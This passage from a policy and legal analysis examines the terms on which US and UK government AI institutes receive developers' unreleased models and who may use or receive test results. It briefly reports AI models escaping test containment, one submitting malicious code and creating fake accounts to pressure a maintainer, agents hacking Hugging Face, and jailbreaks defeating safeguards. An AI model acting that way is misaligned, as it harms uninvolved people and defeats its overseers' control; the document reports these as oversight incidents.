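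A separate rule covers the results of the joint research. The laboratory's director may protect results from dissemination and exempt them from FOIA, the law on public requests for records, if they would have been trade secrets or confidential business information had they come from the company. This protection can last up to five years after the information is developed. In 2021 Congress allowed agencies to extend the period to as long as 30 years for information that may need the time to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. The extension would probably not apply to an attack on a model's safeguards, because the attack is not a product being prepared for market.

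Five years of protection should be enough for most attacks, because the model will probably be obsolete by then. A developer has more reason to worry about the word "may", which allows the director to protect the results but doesn't require it. A careful company would therefore ask for a promise of protection in the agreement itself.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) applies to federal officials whether or not a company has signed a CRADA or a memorandum. An official commits a crime if he or she "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" certain business information without legal authority. The information includes trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official must be dismissed.

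A developer's safeguard documents would very likely qualify. But the threat of prosecution is modest. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from the federal enforcement tracker TRAC, lists two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026.

The act may also leave out an agency's outside contractors and consultants. It names federal officers and employees and a few other groups, such as people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress first added that kind of wording in 1992 to cover consultants to the agency's predecessor, which would have been unnecessary if the act already covered all agency consultants. A contractor who tests models for CAISI might therefore face no criminal penalty for revealing what they learned, unless another law applied. A developer could address this by requiring each contractor to sign a confidentiality agreement.

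All four of the act's verbs concern passing information on, and none concerns using it. A few sections earlier in the same chapter, Congress made it a crime for officials with secret crop information to reveal it or to trade in the crop before the information is public. The trading offence involves no disclosure, and Congress put nothing like it in section 1905.

Courts have read the act the same way. In 1987 a federal appeals court wrote that it "does not bar internal agency use of submitted data". So an official who designed a purchasing trial around a developer's known weak points would not violate the act.

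The law on sharing between agencies is less settled, but the government's lawyers favour allowing it. The fullest discussion is in the Justice Department's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999). It concludes that a housing regulator could give other financial regulators confidential information about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it supervised.

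The Justice Department first reviewed court opinions suggesting that the act covers only public disclosure. One appeals court wrote in 1979 that it seriously doubted whether Congress meant to prohibit "any interagency information transfers", but another court had assumed the opposite without deciding the question. The department didn't decide it either, and relied instead on the act's exception for disclosures "authorized by law". It wrote that the authority need not be explicit, and that the regulator's founding statute was sufficient because under that statute the regulator was expected to work with other agencies.

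CAISI would need similar authority. The Paperwork Reduction Act lets agencies share the answers they collect when they ask ten or more people or companies identical questions. But CAISI has announced agreements with only five developers, and testing a model is quite different from sending out a questionnaire. CAISI could instead cite its duty to coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies. If that duty comes only from the commerce secretary's directions rather than a statute, the argument is weaker than the housing regulator's, though the Justice Department might well accept it.

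The Commerce Department once sided with companies, arguing that the Trade Secrets Act prevented it from giving other agencies the confidential information it collected from exporters. The Justice Department disagreed, concluding in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* that Commerce could release the information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. That opinion relied partly on the Paperwork Reduction Act, so it doesn't automatically extend to CAISI. But it does show that information Commerce promises to keep secret may still reach intelligence officers, even if it is withheld from the public.

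An explicit government promise can give a company a claim over how its data is used. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a pesticide maker's data to assess other companies' products. The court held that this use could be a taking of property, requiring compensation, if the data was submitted in years when a statute expressly promised the company that the agency would not do this. The company had no such claim for data submitted in other years. The Trade Secrets Act made no difference, because it was not a promise about internal use. The promise in that case came from Congress, and a clause in a memorandum may carry less weight, but the decision is a good reason for a developer to get any limit on use in writing.

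### Who controls the results that the government produces?

A test result may have no owner in the ordinary sense, because federal employees' writing has no copyright in the United States and a score or a jailbreak is rarely a patentable invention. Under the ARIA agreement, NIST keeps the rights to anything its employees do invent. Whether a developer can stop officials from releasing or reusing what they found matters more in practice than who owns it, and the law protects those findings less than it protects the documents the developer handed over.

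Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person", which includes companies. Confidential documents about safeguards should qualify easily. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret, overturning a test that had often required proof of competitive harm.

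The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that information the government generates doesn't come from a "person". In a 1969 case that closely resembles AI testing, Consumers Union, which publishes product reviews, asked the Veterans Administration for the results of its hearing aid tests. The agency had obtained the hearing aids from outside, but its own staff had tested them with government equipment. The court held that the exemption didn't cover the results. If a court treated a model like a hearing aid, the exemption wouldn't cover CAISI's scores either.

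Other decisions favour the companies. In 2004 an appeals court held that the exemption could cover government inspectors' observations of a company's raisins, including their weight, colour and sugar content. In 2021 another court protected aviation officials' comments because readers could have worked out an aircraft manufacturer's confidential information from them.

These cases suggest that protection would depend on the type of result. A report that reproduces a developer's list of prohibited requests should keep its protection, and an attack that would reveal how a classifier works might too. A bare score on a hacking test is harder to protect. One appeals court has held that facts about how an airbag performs are not trade secrets, because they don't reveal how the company makes it. A bad score may embarrass a developer, but damage to a company's reputation doesn't by itself make information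 commercial.

The CRADA statute fills this gap by letting an agency treat research results as if they had come from the company. A developer with only a memorandum may lack that protection. The Trade Secrets Act might help, since its wording also covers information that an official learns through an "examination", whoever wrote it down. But the Justice Department's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) describes the act as covering the same kind of information as the FOIA exemption, which would leave out much of what the government produces. Officials could still withhold the details of a dangerous attack by classifying them, but that would protect national security and not necessarily the developer.

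When the FOIA exemption applies, an agency may refuse a request for the information, but the exemption doesn't require it to. Any duty to refuse has to come from another law, usually the Trade Secrets Act. The exemption also doesn't affect how the government uses the information internally.

The laws are no clearer about attack software that testers improve on one company's model and could reuse on another's. CAISI's slides describe an automated system of this kind, which CAISI uses to compare how easily attackers can hijack American and Chinese models.

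### Records that an agency must keep

Federal law makes it difficult for CAISI to promise to destroy everything after a test, which a developer might require to prevent later uses. Under the Federal Records Act, agencies may destroy official records only on schedules the National Archives has approved, and records include material an agency receives as well as material it creates. A test report would almost certainly count as a record, but it is less clear whether a copy of a model's weights would.

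The records rules do not forbid disclosure or limit use. They can increase a developer's risk of both, because information the agency keeps is available to any official with access, and someone can request it under FOIA years later.

Under the ARIA agreement, the one copy that NIST may keep must stay in a secure location, "solely for the purpose of evidencing compliance" with rules such as those on federal records and scientific integrity. This lets the agency meet its legal duty to keep the record, while the company gets a limit on its use instead of complete destruction. CAISI could offer the same term for a developer's safeguard documents and for CAISI's own transcripts of attacks on the developer's models.

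## On what terms does the UK AI Security Institute get access to models?

Britain has published more than the United States about its dealings with AI developers. The government's website has the full texts of its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But these are broad statements about cooperation on AI and cover UK AISI's work in only a few sentences. The terms on which the institute receives unreleased models seem to be in other, unpublished documents.

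### Access since the Bletchley summit

British testing of unreleased models began with a political commitment at the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, to which the UK government invited other governments and leading developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from one session, lists ten companies among the participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. The UK government said in a press release that the plans included collaborating on testing the next generation of models, and that governments hoped to share the outcomes with other countries "where relevant". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented this as an agreement to test models before release.

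A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting. A company can recognise the importance of cooperation without promising to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their new models before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most capable model, without giving the institute time to examine it. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

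Politico relied on unnamed people close to the matter, whose account outsiders could not easily check. The part about Google DeepMind fits what the company later wrote. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023.

Access then improved. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, gave test results for models that were already public. A month later the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by the summer of 2025 its staff were meeting OpenAI's about once a week. Neither side has fully explained the change. By the time of the Seoul summit, the institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, near many of the developers.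 It had also begun joint testing with its US counterpart, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Joint testing may have helped with Clegg's objection, since one round of tests could serve both governments.

Companies can still refuse to give UK AISI access. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That conflicts with Politico's account of Claude 3, though it may be true of the period since testing became routine. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Later that month, the White House requested that US agencies test first, but it dropped the request in October.

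In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### The three published memoranda

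The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department until July 2026, was the British party to all three memoranda. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* in December.

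| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the institute | Continue research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" expanding the existing partnership | Deepen existing work and do joint research on safety, security and resilience |
| Access to models | No term | No term | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
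| Information exchange | Government use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models | Possibly a new "technical information sharing programme" | "Enhanced technical information exchange" on capabilities and their effects |
| Personal data | No term on sharing | No term | Data protection law applies, and any processing between the parties needs a separate agreement |
| Duration | No term | No term | 36 months |
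| Legal force | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| Other agreements | "Without prejudice to any binding agreements" | Same words | Same, but "existing or future" agreements |
| Use of test results | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum mentions access to models. It describes this access as "priority", a term the parties did not define. It could mean access before the public, access before other outside testers, or a quick response to UK AISI's requests.

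The three texts also differ in what information the companies may share. Anthropic's text mentions the company's Economic Index, a set of statistics on how people use its models, which has little to do with safety testing. OpenAI's has the widest audience, because the cooperation may include work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do and what risks they pose. The parties evidently expected other departments to learn something from the partnership, though not necessarily raw test results. Google DeepMind's text lists "indicators of accelerating AI progress" as a topic. These could include facts about the company's own research that competitors would want and that no test of a finished model would uncover.

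All three memoranda also cover the government as a possible customer. Anthropic and DSIT planned to explore AI tools for online public services, OpenAI's memorandum mentions projects in justice, defence and security, and Google DeepMind and Google Cloud were to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. The government therefore tests models that it may also buy. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each address this in one sentence, which states that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Google DeepMind's memorandum has a fuller provision, under which taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for government work.

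That clause is the closest thing to a use restriction in the published British texts. Suppose officials rejected Gemini, Google's main model, because of a weakness that UK AISI had found before release. Google could complain that cooperating had put it at a disadvantage. The government could answer that the clause covers only participation in the memorandum, that the finding came from testing under a separate arrangement, and that the memorandum isn't binding.

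### Evidence of separate agreements

"Without prejudice to any binding agreements" means that the memorandum leaves rights and duties under other agreements unchanged. If Anthropic had a contract requiring UK AISI to delete its documents after each test, the memorandum would not weaken that requirement. But the phrase doesn't prove that any binding agreement exists, because lawyers often include it as a precaution.

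The dates are better evidence. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months before Anthropic signed its memorandum, started testing OpenAI's biological safeguards two months before OpenAI signed its own, and had worked with Google DeepMind for two years before the December text. The parties must already have agreed on some terms for that work, even if only by email. In September 2025 Anthropic also referred to its agreement with the institute, and in May 2026 Microsoft announced that it had signed an agreement for testing its models.

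Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the AI Security Institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details", as the institute confirmed in 2025. As in the United States, the companies probably insisted on some confidentiality terms first. So separate testing terms almost certainly exist, but it's much less certain that they are binding contracts. They could be further memoranda, nondisclosure agreements, or conditions that the two sides agree on for each model. None of the texts seems to be public.

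Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a second memorandum, for research, on the day DSIT published the broad one. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the research memorandum as building on "existing work together on frontier model testing". The testing therefore predates both memoranda and probably has its own terms.

The research memorandum provides for the two teams to share data and ideas, publish jointly and work together. Topics include AI's effect on the economy and how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Isaac and Larter add a third topic, models that harm people's wellbeing while correctly following instructions. They also say Google DeepMind will share its "proprietary models", which the institute's announcement does not mention.

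This overlap could make it unclear whether researchers can publish a finding. If they discovered that one of Google's models could hide its plans from a monitor reading its chain of thought, they would be expected to publish the result under the research memorandum, but the testing terms may require them to keep it confidential because it is also a weakness in a Google product. Nobody outside the two organisations knows which agreement would take priority.

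### UK AISI's own policies

The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described its secrecy rules in a policy on its approach to evaluations. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, summarised the policy in February 2024. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

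Under that wording, the institute chooses what to publish, and "sensitive" could cover almost anything a developer or minister does not want published. The wording doesn't establish whether a developer may veto publication. The restrictions also don't cover what other departments receive or how they use it.

In practice, UK AISI does publish findings that embarrass companies. When it released its first general report on trends in AI, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That changed with the unauthorised actions of July 2026, which the institute described in an incident report and, in more detail, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software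 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

Several weeks after the incident, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from the institute. It gave ITPro no reason, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the publicity influenced the decision. Still, an evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill has an ongoing reason to publish less about them.

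The incident also bears on how safely UK AISI can handle what developers entrust to it. The test environment failed to contain the models, which acted against real people uninvolved in the tests. The institute has since worked on its containment and monitoring. There seems to be no public report of UK AISI leaking a company's secrets, which would be a different kind of failure. The institute does not appear to have published rules on which of its staff may see a developer's documents or where it stores them.

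The institute's 2024 policy calls it "an independent evaluator". It is independent of the developers in that the government pays for it, but it is not independent of ministers. A UK government contract notice describes it as a directorate within its department, which makes it an ordinary part of the civil service. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. Burnham wanted more openness, but no published rule seems to prevent a minister from asking for less, as the US administration did with CAISI.

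The contract notice also offered an outside supplier £5 million to support the institute's research and evaluations, so contractors as well as officials may handle developers' material. It gives the purpose of the work as supporting "key decision-makers regarding AI security risks", which is much broader than helping companies fix their products.

### Ties to intelligence and defence

When the UK government announced the institute's new name in February 2025, it said UK AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI would also set up a team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

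The institute relies on partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre for secret knowledge it needs for its tests, but the government has said little about what the institute passes back to them. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It defends British systems, while other parts of GCHQ collect foreign intelligence, and an unrepaired flaw in a popular AI agent would interest both. No published document seems to settle whether the centre may pass the institute's findings to the rest of GCHQ.

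Google DeepMind's memorandum describes its cyber work with the government in purely defensive terms, as finding and fixing threats "at scale". But that description covers AI tools for protecting the country, not the results of tests on Google's own models.

### Freedom of information and public records

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Anyone may ask for recorded information that the department holds, and officials normally have to answer within 20 working days. They can refuse if an exemption applies, but for most exemptions only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

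| Section | What officials may withhold | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Results of continuing research due for publication, if early release would harm the research or those involved | Yes |
| 23 | Information that comes from, or relates to, listed security bodies such as GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Information whose secrecy national security requires | Yes |
| 41 | Information obtained from someone else, if release would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on | Not in the act, but a court would consider the public interest |
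| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

A developer's safeguard documents fit section 41 well, but UK AISI's own scores and attack methods do not, because the institute's staff produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. The hearing aid case created the same difficulty in the United States. In Britain, section 43 gives companies a second route because it applies regardless of who created the information. A British department that had tested the hearing aids could have withheld the results if release would harm the makers and the public interest favoured secrecy. The public interest in knowing a dangerous AI model's test results could be strong, so a developer can't count on them being withheld.

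Section 23 gives much firmer protection against disclosure. If GCHQ staff helped to design a test, officials could withhold the information those staff supplied without showing that its release would cause harm. Closer work with the intelligence agencies therefore reduces what the public can find out about UK AISI's results.

The testing agreements themselves may be easier to obtain than the results. In 2006 the tribunal that hears information cases held that Derry City Council, which owned an airport, had not "obtained" the terms of its agreement with the airline Ryanair, because the two had agreed on them together. Section 41 therefore did not apply. By the same reasoning, the government couldn't withhold a signed testing agreement merely because both sides had promised to keep it secret. It could still try the exemptions for commercial interests and national security, and it could withhold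 any technical secrets that the developer had written into the text.

As in the United States, the exemptions don't themselves forbid release. Other laws do, chiefly the law of confidence, which can also restrict use. The Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises some damaging disclosures by officials in areas such as intelligence and defence. It also covers information likely to lead to an offence, which might include a working method for getting a model to help with hacking. Britain has no close equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act.

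The Public Records Act 1958 governs what the department keeps. It covers records in any form, so test transcripts and logs would count. Under the guidance of the National Archives, officials select the records worth keeping permanently and dispose of the rest. They normally transfer the selected records to the National Archives within 20 years, but can keep them longer with a minister's approval.

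The act doesn't require UK AISI to delete transcripts by a set date or to keep every transcript, and departments decide how long to hold routine material. UK AISI can therefore promise a developer early deletion more easily than CAISI can, since US agencies need an approved schedule before they destroy anything. Such a promise is still limited, because an official who destroys a record to defeat a freedom of information request commits an offence.

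### Limits on the purposes of use

No published British document seems to limit the purposes for which the government may use the results of tests on developers' models. This finding is firmer for the memoranda than any available about the US agreements, because DSIT published the memoranda in full. But the memoranda don't govern the testing, and the unpublished terms could contain a strict use restriction.

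The only real purpose limit comes from general law. UK data protection rules, which Google DeepMind's memorandum cites, bar an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. This might protect a customer whose conversation ended up in the test material. A record of a classifier's weaknesses contains little or no personal data, so the rule would not help the developer that supplied it.

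### Plans for legislation

After the 2024 election, the Labour government promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and a consultation on those rules. It also planned to give the institute a basis in an act of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so the act would not necessarily have included a power to demand models.

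By the autumn of 2026 ministers were less definite. In a letter on September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Later that month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

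In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten critical gaps in British AI policy. It also acknowledged that a law granting such powers would face a difficulty because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could probably make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have more trouble requiring tests of a model that a company used only at its offices in California.

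In his statement of November 30, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a bill on model testing. He put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI and cyber defences. He also promised to pass a bill on cyber security and resilience, which covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. He wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

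A law that compelled access would also have to govern how officials use it. British statutes that let regulators demand company information often restrict what the regulators may disclose. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, makes it a crime for a financial regulator's staff to reveal a firm's confidential information without a lawful reason. Parliament could write a similar clause for UK AISI and add limits on use. The law would then give developers protections they can now get only through private negotiation, but they could no longer withhold a model if they disliked the terms.

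## Who else can receive the test results?

Government testers normally share their findings with the developer first. The results may then go to other agencies, the White House, allied institutes or the public. Officials have announced most of these routes, usually in press releases, but have published almost no limits on what recipients may do with the results.

### Defence, intelligence and science agencies

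The clearest known instruction to share results is in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed in October 2024. It is an order from the president to his own officials, unlike the memoranda of understanding that the US institute signs with companies. Its addressees include the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA.

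In a national security memorandum, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before and after release. The testers had to check whether a model could help with cyber-attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other models with any of these abilities. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the institute had to share feedback on the risks, and on ways to reduce them, with the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developer. The memorandum also required a report to the president, at least once a year, summarising the institute's findings. The American Institute of Physics noted that the Energy Department took on testing for nuclear risks and had to send the president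 its own annual report.

"Feedback" could mean a short briefing, so the institute could have complied without sharing any transcripts. But Covington mentioned no limit on what the other agencies could do with the feedback.

It is unclear whether the memorandum still applies. Biden issued it to fulfil a section of his 2023 executive order on AI (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but this doesn't automatically cancel a memorandum issued under it. Trump also told officials to review what the government had done under the order, but the outcome for this memorandum doesn't seem to be public. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, marks the memorandum as enacted, which confirms only that Biden issued it.

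The institute launched its main channel to other agencies, the TRAINS taskforce, on November 20, 2024, when the memorandum was certainly in force. The institute chairs the taskforce, which NIST described as putting the memorandum's government-wide approach into practice. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the department's chief office for digital technology and AI; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence agency; and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce continued to expand under Trump, though the memorandum may have lapsed.

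Members receive reports, but NIST wrote that they would also develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in subjects ranging from biological security to "conventional military capabilities". An NSA analyst who takes part in such an exercise learns the result there, so the institute doesn't have to send it to her agency. A clause that stops the institute from passing results to other agencies might therefore achieve little unless it also covers officials from those agencies who help with the testing.

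Some of the people taking part may not be federal employees. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which the nonprofit Battelle runs for the Energy Department, announced that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The Trade Secrets Act may not cover contractors' staff, in which case a developer would have to rely on whatever confidentiality agreements those staff have signed. NIST doesn't seem to have published rules on what taskforce members may take back to their own organisations.

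Classification affects which agencies can receive a result. Biden's memorandum described the testing that the Commerce Department would arrange as "unclassified", while the May 2026 agreements also support classified testing. A classified result can go only to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, which excludes many civilian officials but does little to restrict the NSA.

### The government's purchasing agency

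On March 18, 2026, the institute and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced their memorandum of understanding on procurement. It supports USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out and adopt AI systems.

Under the agreement, CAISI is helping GSA decide how to test AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. GSA announced that CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and try out systems on real government work. The two agencies also planned checklists that others could use.

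Neither announcement mentions giving GSA the results of tests on developers' unreleased models. GSA has only a limited need for them, because it can test the finished product itself on the tasks its customers care about. A purchasing official would also learn little about the version for sale from a score for an early version without safeguards.

Information can still pass from one programme to the other through testing methods. Suppose CAISI's testers learned from a developer's confidential documents that its filter misses requests in a certain cipher. If they then added that cipher to GSA's checklist, purchasing officials would find the weakness without seeing the documents. NIST wrote that the partnership builds on CAISI's "ongoing work with leading AI companies", which might mean only general experience of testing. Neither agency has announced a rule that separates general experience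 from what one company disclosed in confidence. The United States also has no published equivalent of the clause in Google DeepMind's British memorandum saying that taking part should neither help nor harm the company in bids for government work.

### The White House

CAISI is part of the executive branch, so the White House has always been able to ask for its findings. The 2024 memorandum gave the White House a formal way to receive them, through the national security adviser. In 2026, White House officials gained more direct influence over the people who do the testing.

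Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute, according to Reuters, which cited The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the change was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

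In November an Associated Press story on ABC News reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story did not name the office and relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

None of these accounts mentions the transfer of particular test results, though staff usually tell the office they report to what they have found. Because the request was informal, there may be no written order saying what staff should report, who else in the office may see it, or what it is for. The 2024 memorandum at least specified which official would receive the institute's feedback and what kind of risk it should cover.

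Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both predictions could be right. The institute is poorly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

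Developers have a narrower reason to care, because Kratsios and Cairncross help set policy for the companies that CAISSI tests. A result that reaches them could influence that policy as well as product repairs. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. The appointment doesn't by itself entitle intelligence agencies to test results, but Clayton, who oversees those agencies, is now well placed to ask for them.

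### Allied institutes

In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their two institutes. The Press and Journal reported that the institutes would align their scientific approaches, exchange information and staff, and test models together. The agreement took effect immediately, and the British government planned similar partnerships with other countries.

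The newspaper's account mentions no requirement to get a developer's consent before one institute passes information to the other. The British institute sent its US counterpart the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

Joint testing makes it harder to control results through a rule on onward sharing, because both institutes have the findings from the start and neither has to send them to the other. Each institute's copy is subject to its own country's laws. Section 27 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers confidential information from other states, so British officials have an extra ground for refusing public requests for anything the Americans supply in confidence. The section does not govern which other British departments may read it.

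Britain made further agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024 and with Australia in May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information and expertise on emerging capabilities and risks and on good testing practice, doing joint research, and supporting an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI. Australia was still setting up its own institute at the time.

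"Information on emerging capabilities and risks" could mean a general briefing on how quickly models are improving at hacking, or what UK AISI learned from testing one company's unreleased model. The overview doesn't specify which. It also doesn't mention commercial secrets or limits on use, but it is only a short summary, and the memorandum itself may cover both.

Suppose CAISI tells UK AISI about a weakness in an American model, and UK AISI wants to warn its Australian partner. Intelligence agencies commonly require the recipient to ask the original source before passing information on. The institutes may do the same, though none of the published descriptions mentions it. If the developer has no agreement with Australia, its only protection would be the conditions CAISI and UK AISI attached to the information.

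### Washington's request to test first

In September 2026 the US government tried to control the British institute's access to new models, before there were any test results to share. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

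The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A senior administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with allies. The official explained that the companies are American and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

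The security argument is partly persuasive. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the US government would want to repair its systems before more people get access. Each additional tester also adds some risk of a leak. But the argument explains a short delay better than a general rule, because British systems run much of the same software and UK AISI's findings could help both governments repair it.

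It is less clear that this had always been the policy. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. His account and the official's would both be accurate if US agencies had finished testing the model first. Otherwise, either the policy was new or the government had not applied it consistently.

Koopman and Stan both wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners, which fits their explanation. But Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. It had withheld the model weeks before Politico's story, and the date of the request is not public.

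The companies were not ordered to comply, but they had good reason to take the request seriously. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer might reasonably have expected that refusing the request would lead to a legal restriction.

If UK AISI can't examine a model, it can't compare its own findings with the US institute's and has to depend on what that institute chooses to tell it. The US institute could have shared its results under the 2024 memorandum between the two institutes, but neither Koopman nor Stan mentioned any offer to do so.

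On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times. Neither the request nor its withdrawal seems to have been published, so nothing public would prevent the White House from making the same request about the next model.

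### The public

In 2024 the two institutes made public some of what they had learned from testing unreleased models. They published a joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and another on o1 in December, each after the developer had released the model. The reports compared the models with earlier ones on tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and explained how the institutes had run the tests. The report on Claude also disclosed that publicly available jailbreaks had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Because those jailbreaks were already public, disclosing the weakness gave attackers nothing new.

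The institutes still chose whether to publish. No public document required them to report on every model, so a policy change could end the practice, and one did in June 2026.

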